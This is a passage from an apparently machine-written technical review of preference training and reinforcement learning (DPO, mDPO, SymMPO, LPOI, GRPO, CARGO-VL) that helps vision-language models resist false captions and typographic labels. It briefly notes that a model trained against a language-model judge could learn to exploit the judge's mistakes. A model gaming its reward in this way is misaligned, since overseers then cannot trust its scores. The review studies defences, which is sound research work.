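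$$\text{distraction} \approx 27 - 0.26 \times \text{accuracy},$$

with both quantities in per cent. A model that gets 90% of the questions right from the picture alone should be distracted on about 4% of those, and one that gets 50% right on about 14%. Shrinking the pictures, which made them harder to see, increased distraction in the same way. Training that merely improved a model's answers about charts and paintings should therefore lower its distraction rate, even if it learned nothing about captions. A run on picture questions without captions would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

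The models in this study have 2 to 8 billion parameters, but larger ones have the problem too. On the harder set, Gemini 3.5 Flash was distracted on 9.1% of the questions it could answer from the picture, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 11.7%. These rates are rough, since the set has only 125 captions. Zhou and colleagues trained on false captions but tested on irrelevant ones, so their results don't show how well the models resist a caption that contradicts the picture. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on conflicting evidence and tested it on passages that contradicted each other. The gains were partial and depended on which passage came first.

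## Preference training that rewards answers grounded in the image

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows a model only the answer it should give, while direct preference optimization (DPO) also shows it an answer to avoid. DPO seems well suited to text dominance, because whoever adds a false label to a picture knows exactly which wrong answer the label could cause. But nearly all the published work on DPO for vision-language assistants concerns hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't in the picture. In the one direct comparison on conflicting text, DPO did worse than SFT, though the comparison was a poor test of pictures with misleading labels.

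### How DPO scores a pair of answers

For an image $v$, a question $q$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO reduces

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid v,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid v,q)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid v,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid v,q)}\right).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model being trained, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the original.

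Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has brought the log-ratios to +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The loss has fallen from $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ before training, when both log-ratios were zero, to $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 5) = -\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one also give a loss of 0.47, although the chosen answer is now only 37% as likely as it was originally. DPO can therefore make a good answer less likely, as long as it reduces the bad answer's probability by a larger factor.

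### Pairs for a mislabelled photograph

For the photograph of a monitor with "Remote Control" written over it, the chosen answer is "computer monitor" and the rejected answer is "remote control". The same format also works for questions that need the writing:

| Question | Writing in the picture | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is present? | "Remote Control" (added) | computer monitor | remote control |
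| What name is on the computer? | "iMac", and "dell" (added) | iMac | dell |
| What name is on the computer? | "iMac", and "dell" (added) | iMac | computer monitor |
| What is in the jar? | "sugar" (original label) | sugar, according to the label | white powder |

The third pair targets a mistake LLaVA made after object-only SFT, when it named the object even though the user had asked about the text. More SFT could only train the model on the correct answer, "iMac", again, which might not stop the mistake, whereas DPO can penalize the wrong answer directly.

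The best rejected answers are probably mistakes the model already makes, since lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer changes little. A builder could run the original model on the attacked pictures and use its wrong answers as the rejected answers.

### Preferences a model can learn without looking

DPO's central weakness with images is that a model can often identify the preferred answer from the text alone. If a training set contained only the monitor pair, the model could reduce the loss by making "computer monitor" more likely for every picture. In a larger set, the clue may be subtler. For example, if the true objects are mostly common and the false labels include many rare ones, the model can learn to prefer the more common name.

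In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how much the pictures contribute to preference training by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open assistant, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the pictures and once without them. On MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, the model trained without pictures did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

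More recent work points the same way. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,700 pairs and tracked two quantities for each answer:

$$R = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid v,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,q)}, \qquad B = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}.$$

$R$ and $B$ are the answer's log-ratios with and without the picture, respectively. $R - B$ is the change in how much the picture adds to the answer's log-probability. For the chosen answers, $B$ grew faster than $R$, so the picture's contribution shrank.

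The model may simply have learned the style of the chosen answers, so this doesn't prove that it uses the image less. However, Chen and Li also had people check descriptions of 100 photographs. Plain DPO reduced mentions of absent objects but increased nearly every other kind of error they counted, such as wrong attributes, numbers and relations. *DA-DPO* (2026) warns that multimodal DPO is still prone to overfitting, especially when the preference data are imbalanced, so imbalance probably makes such problems worse.

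### Early recipes for rejected answers

In 2024, several groups tried to make DPO rely more on the picture by choosing the answers differently. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, sampled the rejected answers from the model without showing it the picture. For the chosen answers, they used a decoding method called M3ID, which amplifies the picture's influence on each token:

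$$\ell^* = \ell_c + \frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t}(\ell_c - \ell_u), \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Here $\ell_c$ and $\ell_u$ are a token's log-probabilities with and without the picture, $t$ is its position in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the correction grows. It grows because the picture's influence fades as an answer gets longer. M3ID leaves out the correction when the model already gives one next token a high probability, to avoid penalizing obvious words.

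On LLaVA 13B, the decoding method M3ID alone reduced the share of hallucinated objects in captions by 25% and improved accuracy by 21% on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Adding preference training with DPO increased these improvements only slightly, to 28% and 24%.

The method needs no human labels, and developers could adapt it to text that accompanies an image. A model given a false caption but no image will mostly give the caption's answer, which can serve as the rejected response. The model's answer when given the image without the caption can serve as the chosen response, although some of these answers will be wrong.

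*Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents BPO, a method that uses correct answers from existing datasets and makes the rejected ones in two ways. The researchers added noise to the image features so that the model would guess, and they had its language model rewrite correct answers to include plausible mistakes. They report fewer hallucinated objects and better results on several benchmarks.

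About a third of BPO's roughly 168,000 source examples contain images with a lot of text. Some of its rejected answers should therefore misreport that text, and training against them would reward accurate reading. But BPO never adds text that contradicts the scene, so the model gets little practice at ignoring text.

### Keeping the answer and changing the picture

Wang and colleagues' own solution, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which the words stay the same and only the picture differs:

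$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid v,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid v,q)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid v',q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid v',q)}\right).$$

The rejected picture $v'$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original, so it usually lacks the information needed for the answer. If the model ignores the picture, both terms have the same value and the loss stays at $\log 2$ throughout training. The loss can fall only if the model makes the chosen answer depend on the picture.

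mDPO also adds an anchor that keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid v,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid v,q)} - \delta\right).$$

With the default $\delta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the anchor loss is 0.60 when the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2 and 0.74 when it is −1. It therefore distinguishes the two cases in the earlier example, which have the same DPO loss. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO, image and anchor losses.

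On Bunny, mDPO reduced hallucinations much more than DPO did. Object HalBench measures the share of a model's descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the picture. This share was 43.0% before training, 44.3% after DPO and 27.0% after mDPO. Removing the image comparison from mDPO raised it to 40.3%, and removing the anchor raised it to 34.3%, so the image comparison contributed more. The descriptions also became somewhat less complete, as the share of pictured objects that Bunny mentioned on another test, AMBER, fell from 75.6% to 67.4%.

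The choice of rejected picture matters a lot. When Wang and colleagues used a random picture instead of a crop of the original, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.7%, about the same as with no image comparison. An unrelated picture is too easy to tell apart from the original.

mDPO's most relevant result for text–image conflicts concerns questions with a false premise. On these questions in MMHalBench, Bunny's average score out of 6 was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. There are only about 12 such questions, but the difference is large. It suggests that an image comparison can teach a model to check a user's claim against the picture, even without training data made for that purpose.

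Random crops would be risky with mislabelled photographs. A crop could cut off the label "Remote Control" and leave enough of the monitor to recognize it. The loss would then lower the probability of the answer "computer monitor", even though the crop supports that answer better than the full photograph does.

For the mislabelled photograph, a suitable rejected picture would show a different object with the same words written over it. For a question about the text, it could show the same computer with "iMac" replaced by another name. Using the clean photograph as the preferred picture and the mislabelled one as the rejected picture would be worse, because it would reward the model for being less sure of "computer monitor" whenever the false label appears, which is the behaviour that training should remove.

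### Swapping the answers between two pictures

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object to mDPO on theoretical grounds. The derivation of DPO gives each answer a reward

$$r(v,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid v,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,q)} + \beta \log Z(v,q),$$

where $Z(v,q)$ is a sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute in practice. When two answers share a picture and a question, they share this term, and it cancels. When the pictures differ, a remainder of $\beta \log Z(v,q) - \beta \log Z(v',q)$ is left over, and mDPO simply drops it. mDPO's image loss can still be useful without this remainder, as its results show, but it no longer follows from the theory behind DPO.

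Their alternative, SymMPO, takes two similar pictures, $v$ and $v'$, and the right answer for each, $y$ and $y'$. Each answer is the chosen one for its own picture and the rejected one for the other. Let

$$d(v) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid v,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,q)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid v,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid v,q)}$$

be the model's learned preference for $y$ over $y'$ when it sees $v$. The pair loss is then

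$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(d(v)) - \log \sigma(-d(v')).$$

Every comparison now involves two answers to the same picture, so $Z$ cancels. SymMPO adds the ordinary DPO loss, an anchor for both chosen answers, and a small penalty when the two preferences differ in strength.

The swap also prevents a model from reducing its pair loss while ignoring the images, and this benefit doesn't depend on $Z$. For such a model, $d(v)$ and $d(v')$ are equal, so lowering one term of the loss raises the other, and the total can't fall below its value before training, $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. A builder could get the same protection for conflict data with ordinary DPO pairs by making each answer to a question chosen as often as it is rejected.

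This still wouldn't stop a model from rejecting whatever is written in the picture. If a monitor carries the words "Remote Control" and a remote control carries the words "Computer monitor", the unwritten answer is right both times. Adding truthful labels closes this gap:

| Object | Added word | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitor | "Remote Control" | computer monitor | remote control |
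| monitor | "Computer monitor" | computer monitor | remote control |
| remote control | "Remote Control" | remote control | computer monitor |
| remote control | "Computer monitor" | remote control | computer monitor |

A model that always follows the word gets two of these four pairs right, and so does a model that always rejects it. Only the object predicts the chosen answer in all four. With only two candidate answers, half of the labels have to be truthful, rather than one in four.

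Liu and colleagues took 21,400 pictures with prompts from existing datasets and paired each picture with its nearest neighbour according to CLIP, without using misleading labels. They had one open assistant describe each picture in detail and sampled several answers from the model they wanted to train. A language model then compared these answers with the description and wrote a chosen answer from the matching claims and a rejected one from the contradictory claims. Any mistake in the description can therefore end up in the training data.

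When LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on the same data with each method, 49.0% of its MMHalBench answers contained hallucinations with DPO, 50.0% with mDPO and 42.7% with SymMPO. SymMPO had 7 fewer such answers than mDPO, out of 96. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions was 71.3% with DPO, 80.6% with mDPO and 82.6% with SymMPO, so most of the gain over DPO came with the image comparison that mDPO already had. These results fit the theoretical argument, but the differences between mDPO and SymMPO are too small to show that the leftover $Z$ term does much harm.

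### Hiding the object step by step

*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) replaces the single rejected picture with a ranked list of pictures. An object detector finds an important object mentioned in the chosen answer or the question. LPOI makes copies of the picture in which a mask covers more and more of that object. With a list of five, the mask covers 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the box around the object, and a visual marker such as a red circle draws attention to it. A second assistant checks that the fully masked picture no longer supports the chosen answer. If it still does, LPOI picks another object.

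For the $k$-th picture in a list of length $K$, let

$$S_k = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid v_k,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid v_k,q)}.$$

LPOI trains the model to rank the pictures by how much of the object is visible:

$$L_{\text{list}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{S_j}}.$$

The first term compares the original picture with all five, the next compares the 25% mask with the remaining four, and so on. A model that ignores the pictures gives every $S_k$ the same value, so its loss stays at $\log(5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2) \approx 4.79$. The full objective again includes the DPO loss and mDPO's anchor.

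LPOI worked somewhat better with longer lists of pictures. On Idefics2-8B, the Object HalBench hallucination rate was 7.3% with three pictures, 6.7% with four and 5.3% with five. The original model already hallucinated little, with a rate of 6.3%, so training with three or four pictures made it slightly worse.

For mislabelled photographs, the mask would have to hide the monitor and leave "Remote Control" readable, so that the evidence for the right answer disappears while the misleading word remains. This is difficult if the word lies across the object. The ranking is also debatable for object questions, because a monitor with a quarter of its screen covered is still obviously a monitor. LPOI may therefore teach a model to be less confident in answers that are still correct.

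The three methods' results on Object HalBench also show how much the training data matter. These are the shares of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mention an absent object, in per cent:

| Experiments by | Original | DPO | mDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 54.7 | 49.0 | 35.7 | |
| Liu and colleagues | 56.5 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 (SymMPO) |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | 49.7 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 24.3 (LPOI) |

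Plain DPO has both the best and the worst trained results in this table. The best, 12.9%, came from pairs based on LLaVA's own answers. The two weaker results used 10,000 pairs from a public dataset of answers by 12 different assistants. The experiments also differ in number of pairs and training settings, so the source of the answers may not fully explain the gap. Still, a team would be wise to improve its pairs before trying a more complicated loss.

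Liu and colleagues suggest that SymMPO and mDPO did worse than DPO here because the machine-written descriptions missed fine details. That explanation seems incomplete, since DPO used the same descriptions.

### Effects on reading and general ability

M3ID with DPO, BPO, mDPO, SymMPO and LPOI all aim to reduce hallucination, and their developers tested them mostly on that. A model that no longer describes objects missing from the image, such as a fire hydrant, can still be misled by a false label that says "Remote Control". Lower hallucination rates also don't show whether the model can still read a sign.

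Chen and Li provide some evidence on reading. They propose a penalty that applies when an answer becomes more likely without the picture:

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}{p_\theta(y \mid q)}\right).$$

They tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B against DPO and against DPO with an anchor like mDPO's. The table gives the share of MMHalBench answers with hallucinations, and accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, and on GQA, which asks about everyday scenes, all in per cent:

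| Training | Hallucinations | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 45.8 | 62.0 |
| DPO | 66 | 42.2 | 55.5 |
| DPO with anchor | 54 | 44.5 | 57.6 |
| DPO with anchor and penalty | 43 | 44.6 | 57.3 |

Plain DPO lowered the model's reading accuracy by 3.6 points, and the anchor recovered most of the loss. This makes the anchor a sensible default for conflict data, where reading is easy to damage. The penalty reduced hallucinations further and barely affected reading.

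Chen and Li say that their penalty avoids the usual trade-off with general ability, and this holds in comparison with DPO. But compared with the model before this training, the final version lost 4.7 points on GQA while gaining a few points on some other tests.

The penalty could also backfire with side text, because $q$ would then include the caption. When a correct caption contains the answer, that answer should be likely even without the picture, and the penalty would discourage this. It would make sense to omit the penalty for the text-only examples that Deng and colleagues found necessary, and for questions that only the caption can answer.

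Preference training also reduced a newer model's general ability. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on pictures of rare but real scenes that contradict common expectations. They first asked each question without the picture, then measured how often the model kept its wrong guess after seeing the picture. NaPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate noisy preference data, lowered this rate from 42.7% to 37.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but accuracy on four general tests fell by 3 to 6 points.

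Ma and colleagues got a slightly lower rate, 35.1%, from SFT on text-only descriptions of unusual facts, and the four general scores changed by less than 2 points. They designed this SFT method, so they may have tuned it more carefully than NaPO. In their test, the picture also conflicts with the model's prior knowledge, while a false label gives the model new, explicit evidence. Even so, the result is a reason to try SFT first.

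Preference pairs that always favour the answer grounded in the image could also make a model stubborn. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found that assistants often agree with users who contradict the image, and that efforts to reduce this also made the models less willing to accept corrections. A dataset should therefore include some pairs in which the user or the caption is right.

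### SFT and DPO on conflicting passages

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have built preference pairs from typographic attacks or from photographs with false captions. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) uses a similar format, pairing a model's answer to a passage given as text (preferred) with its answer to a picture of the same passage (rejected). Training on these pairs could help the model read text in pictures, but both versions of the passage contain the same information, so the model doesn't practice choosing between conflicting sources.

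In the most direct test, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA, once with SFT and once with DPO. They measured its image-over-text gap on pairs of conflicting passages, one given as text and the other as a rendered image. As before, a negative gap means the model favours the text.

| Training | Image first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −69.0 → −67.1 | 73.8 → 52.0 |
| DPO | −68.9 → −88.1 | 68.5 → 65.6 |

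SFT narrowed the gap in both orders, though only slightly when the image came first. DPO made the imbalance clearly worse when the image came first and barely changed it when the text came first. Lee and colleagues conclude that SFT had moderate success and that DPO didn't improve the balance.

A gap of −68.9 means that the model followed the image in 16% of the cases where it consistently followed one of the passages, and a gap of −88.1 means 6%. With about 270 test inputs in each order, DPO's improvement from 68.5 to 65.6 corresponds to only three or four answers, and SFT's smaller improvement corresponds to roughly the same number. The two large changes correspond to more than 20 answers each.

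Before training, the model mostly followed whichever passage came last. Neither training set addressed this tendency directly. Each DPO example contained a question and a single rendered passage with a false answer. The chosen answer was the original fact, and the rejected answer was the false one from the passage. The model could satisfy this preference by relying less on rendered passages. Consistent with this, the gap moved towards the text in both orders.

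Lee and colleagues used 1,834 items of this kind for each method but gave SFT another 786 examples in which an image contradicted a written claim. Only those extra examples required the model to compare two sources, which may be why SFT did better. SFT also used twice DPO's learning rate. Because of these differences, the experiment can't show that DPO itself is the weaker method.

The data also rewarded recall, which is different from grounding. The original fact doesn't appear anywhere in the input, so the model has to remember it and trust it over the page. A model that did this too readily would read invoices and forms poorly, because the page is normally the best source for what they contain.

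In one check, SFT made the model less likely to follow misleading passages without making it less likely to follow reliable ones. The share of cases in which the model consistently followed a single rendered passage fell from 92.9% to 83.3% when the passage was misleading and rose from 80.4% to 83.9% when it was reliable. Lee and colleagues report no such check for DPO, so it is unknown whether DPO made the model less likely to follow correct passages.

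The images contained only printed text, so the results provide little evidence about whether DPO would help a model recognize a mislabelled monitor. A fairer test would use the same photographs for SFT and DPO, with questions about objects, questions about text, and truthful labels. SFT would use the chosen answers, and DPO would use the same answers paired with the model's own mistakes. Running DPO with and without an anchor would also show whether the anchor preserves the model's ability to read text when the pictures contain misleading words.

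## Reinforcement learning on matched versions of one question

SFT and DPO train the model on answers written or collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. On questions with false premises, reinforcement learning has worked better than SFT with a tenth of the examples. It has helped much less when the picture is right and the text beside it is wrong, which is the central case of text dominance.

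### How GRPO works

Scoring is useful when a good answer can take many forms. If the user asks about the buttons on a remote control that isn't in the picture, "There is no remote control" and "I can only see a monitor" are both good replies. SFT directly trains only the wording in the dataset, while a scorer can reward both replies.

GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same input and compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

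$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers the object question about the monitor labelled "Remote Control" four times. It says "computer monitor" once, for a reward of 1, and "remote control" three times, for a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then maximizes

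$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its token $t$ divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to change a token's probability a lot in one step. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

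*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that without this penalty a model may lose its ability to understand images or write coherent language. It uses GRPO partly to save memory. PPO, an older and more common algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the reward an answer is likely to earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which roughly halves the memory needed.

GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of answers, so the model learns nothing from a question when every answer gets the same reward. A false label that leads the model to a wrong answer every time is therefore useless as a training example. If the model answers correctly 5% of the time, a group of two contains both a right and a wrong answer in only 9.5% of cases, and a group of eight does in 34%. Running SFT first makes right answers more common.

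GRPO can improve visual question answering with little data. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with 440 pictures. Accuracy rose on all four of their question sets, including the hardest, whose questions another model wrote from the pictures alone. They describe this as reduced reliance on text, but the model may have become better at interpreting pictures, and none of the questions came with misleading text.

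### Rewarding a model for noticing a false premise

In July 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared prompting, SFT and reinforcement learning on MMMC, their set of questions with false premises. The prompt told the model to check whether the image contained what the question mentioned. SFT used 10,000 examples with target answers. Reinforcement learning used 1,000 examples and REINFORCE++, an algorithm related to GRPO. Llama-3.3-70B compared each sampled answer with the target and gave a reward of +1 if the two meant the same thing and −1 if they didn't.

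The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the false premise, as judged by GPT-4o. Llama-3.3-70B's judgments show a similar pattern, but Llama also supplied the reward, so a model could have learned to exploit Llama's mistakes.

| Model | Before | Prompt | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 71 | 70 | 70 | 57 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84 | 85 | 52 | 30 |
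| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67 | 50 | 43 | 31 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41 | 60 | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48 | 37 | 32 | 20 |

Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rate for all five models. The prompt helped two of them a lot but made Qwen2-VL-2B much worse.

InstructBLIP's apparent improvement is not real. Its rate varied widely between three training runs, and the average quality of its answers fell from 1.85 to 1.48 on a 0–4 scale. Shown a photograph of a hummingbird and asked how many fins the fish had, the trained model repeated that the photo showed no fish until it reached the length limit. During training, its answers had suddenly grown to the maximum length after about 300 episodes (each episode is one sampled and scored answer).

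Zhang and colleagues say they used only 1,000 examples because longer reinforcement learning makes the model collapse. Their results suggest that this depends on the model, since LLaVA-NeXT didn't collapse even after 100,000 episodes. Its hallucination rate fell from 64% after 2,000 episodes to 29% after 10,000, but only to 26% after 100,000.

The type of false premise also matters. After reinforcement learning, the share of questions in which Qwen2-VL-7B accepted the false premise fell from 42% to 14% for absent objects, from 54% to 26% for wrong attributes, and from 63% to 40% for wrong relations, such as a cat described as on the table when it is on the floor. Relations are probably harder because the model detects the error less often, so it produces fewer objections for the reward to reinforce.

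Because MMMC has no valid questions, this reward could also teach a model to object without looking at the picture. Zhang and colleagues tested for side effects on nine general benchmarks, including OCRBench, which tests reading. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores barely changed on most of them, and LLaVA-1.5's were stable too. InstructBLIP lost about half its score on one benchmark after SFT and about three-quarters on two others after reinforcement learning.

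The stable scores make it unlikely that the other models learned to deny everything. But several of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a model that has to pick an option has little chance to object to the question. Testing the models on the original, valid questions would be more direct, and rewarding correct answers to them during training would discourage blanket denial.

Newer models also need this training less. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) reports that without the training, LLaVA accepted 85% of MMMC's false premises and Qwen3-VL accepted 27%. It reports 42% for LLaVA-NeXT, much lower than Zhang and colleagues found, so figures from the two studies shouldn't be mixed.

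### Scoring four versions together

CARGO-VL (Jiang et al., August 2026) jointly scores a model's answers to all four versions of an XMC question: aligned, image correct, text correct and both wrong. The model should answer the first three and abstain on the last. A policy that always follows one source, or always abstains, fails on at least two of the four.

Training starts from a model that has already had SFT on the same data. Each update then works as follows:

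1. The model answers all four versions. These four answers form one rollout, and the model produces two rollouts per question.
2. A labelling program marks each answer as matching the image, the text, both or neither, or as an abstention. It uses fixed rules for clear cases and Qwen3.5-27B for the rest, and it doesn't know the right answer.
3. On each of the three answerable versions, the model earns 1 point for answering at all, 0.8 for matching the right source and 1 for the right answer, so at most 2.8. On the both-wrong version, it earns 1 point for abstaining.
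4. The program adds a transition reward and a soft minimum, which depend on all four answers.
5. It subtracts penalties, and the better of the two rollouts is reinforced over the other.

The transition reward is

$$r_{\text{trans}} = 0.4\,r_{\text{same}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{source}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{switch}}.$$

$r_{\text{same}}$ is 1 if the model answers all three answerable versions correctly, and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{source}}$ is the share of those versions on which its answer matches the right source. $r_{\text{switch}}$ is 1 if it answers those three and abstains on the fourth, whether or not the answers are right.

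With $r_c$ for the points on version $c$, the total before penalties is

$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_c r_c + 0.5\,r_{\text{trans}} + 0.3\,\text{softmin}(r), \qquad \text{softmin}(r) = -0.2\log\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_c e^{-r_c/0.2}\Big).$$

The soft minimum is close to the lowest of the four scores, so a model can't fully make up for failing on one version by doing well on the others.

Suppose the question asks for a year, the right answer is 2019, and the text in the image-correct version gives 2020. A model that always follows the text answers 2020 and earns 1 point for answering, but none for the source or the year. The table compares this policy with one that also follows the text but abstains when both sources are wrong, and with a perfect policy.

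| | Always follows the text | Follows the text but abstains when both are wrong | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Only image correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Only text correct | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.35 |
| Transition term | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Soft-minimum term | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| **Total** | **1.83** | **2.49** | **3.23** |

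A policy that always follows the image also scores 1.83, so the reward doesn't favor either source. Always abstaining scores only 0.27. The middle column is more worrying because a model can get more than three-quarters of the perfect score while still following every false text.

The exact weights may matter less than they seem to. If CARGO-VL standardizes rewards as GRPO does, then with two rollouts the better one always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap. A reward term would then affect training only when it changes which rollout scores higher or breaks a tie.

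### Penalties that adjust during training

CARGO-VL penalizes three things: answering when both sources are wrong, abstaining when an answer is available, and missing the exact answer. After every fourth update, the program measures how often each occurs on a separate batch of 16 items and adjusts the penalties. For answers given when both sources are wrong, the rule is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.05\,(\text{observed rate} - 0.35),$$

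with $\lambda$ kept between 0 and 10. If the model answers 55% of the both-wrong items, the penalty weight rises by 0.01. If it answers fewer than 35%, the weight falls. The corresponding limit for needless abstention is 10%.

The program subtracts the penalties from each rollout's reward before comparing the two versions of the question. If it subtracted one penalty for the whole batch, every reward would fall by the same amount, and the penalty would cancel out when GRPO compares each reward with the group's average.

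### The image-correct case stays below half

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA and tested it on 283 held-out questions, each in all four versions. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Aligned | Only image correct | Only text correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 41.8 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| SFT | 98.7 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 92.2 |
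| SFT, then GRPO | 99.0 | 43.1 | 99.6 | 96.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO with visual bonus | 99.3 | 43.5 | 99.3 | 95.1 |
| SFT, then CARGO-VL | 99.1 | 48.1 | 100.0 | 98.2 |

GRPO in the third row uses only the points for individual answers. The visual bonus in the fourth row also rewards sensitivity to changes in the picture. *CFPO* (2026) similarly extends GRPO by rewarding a difference between the model's output probabilities with and without a visual intervention.

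When only the image is right, CARGO-VL does best but still fails on more than half of the questions. It beats SFT by 4.3 points, or about 12 of the 283 questions. When only the text is right, it makes no mistakes. The trained model is therefore still strongly text-dominant, and its behaviour is roughly halfway between the middle and right-hand columns of the reward table.

Part of the difficulty may be the images. The test questions come from CMC-Bench, which Catapang built from chart questions and MMMU, a set of university-level problems (*When Image and Text Disagree*, 2026). The answer is probably harder to get from these images than from the text. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the model answers correctly from the image alone. CARGO-VL would have nearly solved the conflict problem if that figure were 50%, but made very little progress on it if the figure were 90%.

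The small groups may also limit how much the model learns. On a question where the model almost always follows the text, both rollouts will usually make the same mistake, so comparing them will not favour answers based on the image.

When both sources are wrong, the benchmark accepts either an abstention or an answer that matches neither source, such as an invented year, so high accuracy on these cases doesn't show that the model abstains. The training reward, however, gives credit only for abstaining. Catapang warns against merging the two behaviours. In tests of four open models, Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave unsupported answers on 51.9%.

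Jiang and colleagues report separate rates for abstentions and unsupported answers, but these are inconsistent with their accuracies. For CARGO-VL, the two rates add up to 60.5% of conflict items, whereas the accuracies allow at most about 50% across the three conflict versions. Leaving out the text-correct version would make CARGO-VL's rates possible, but not the untrained model's. The near-even split they report between following the image and following the text has a similar problem, so the accuracies are the safer evidence.

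### What the added parts contribute

Removing the transition reward lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 44.9% when only the image was right, and from 98.2% to 95.4% when both sources were wrong. Replacing the adaptive penalties with fixed ones lowered these to 44.9% and 94.0%. Each drop on the image-correct version is about nine questions, so the transition reward and the adaptive penalties both seem to help, but not by much.

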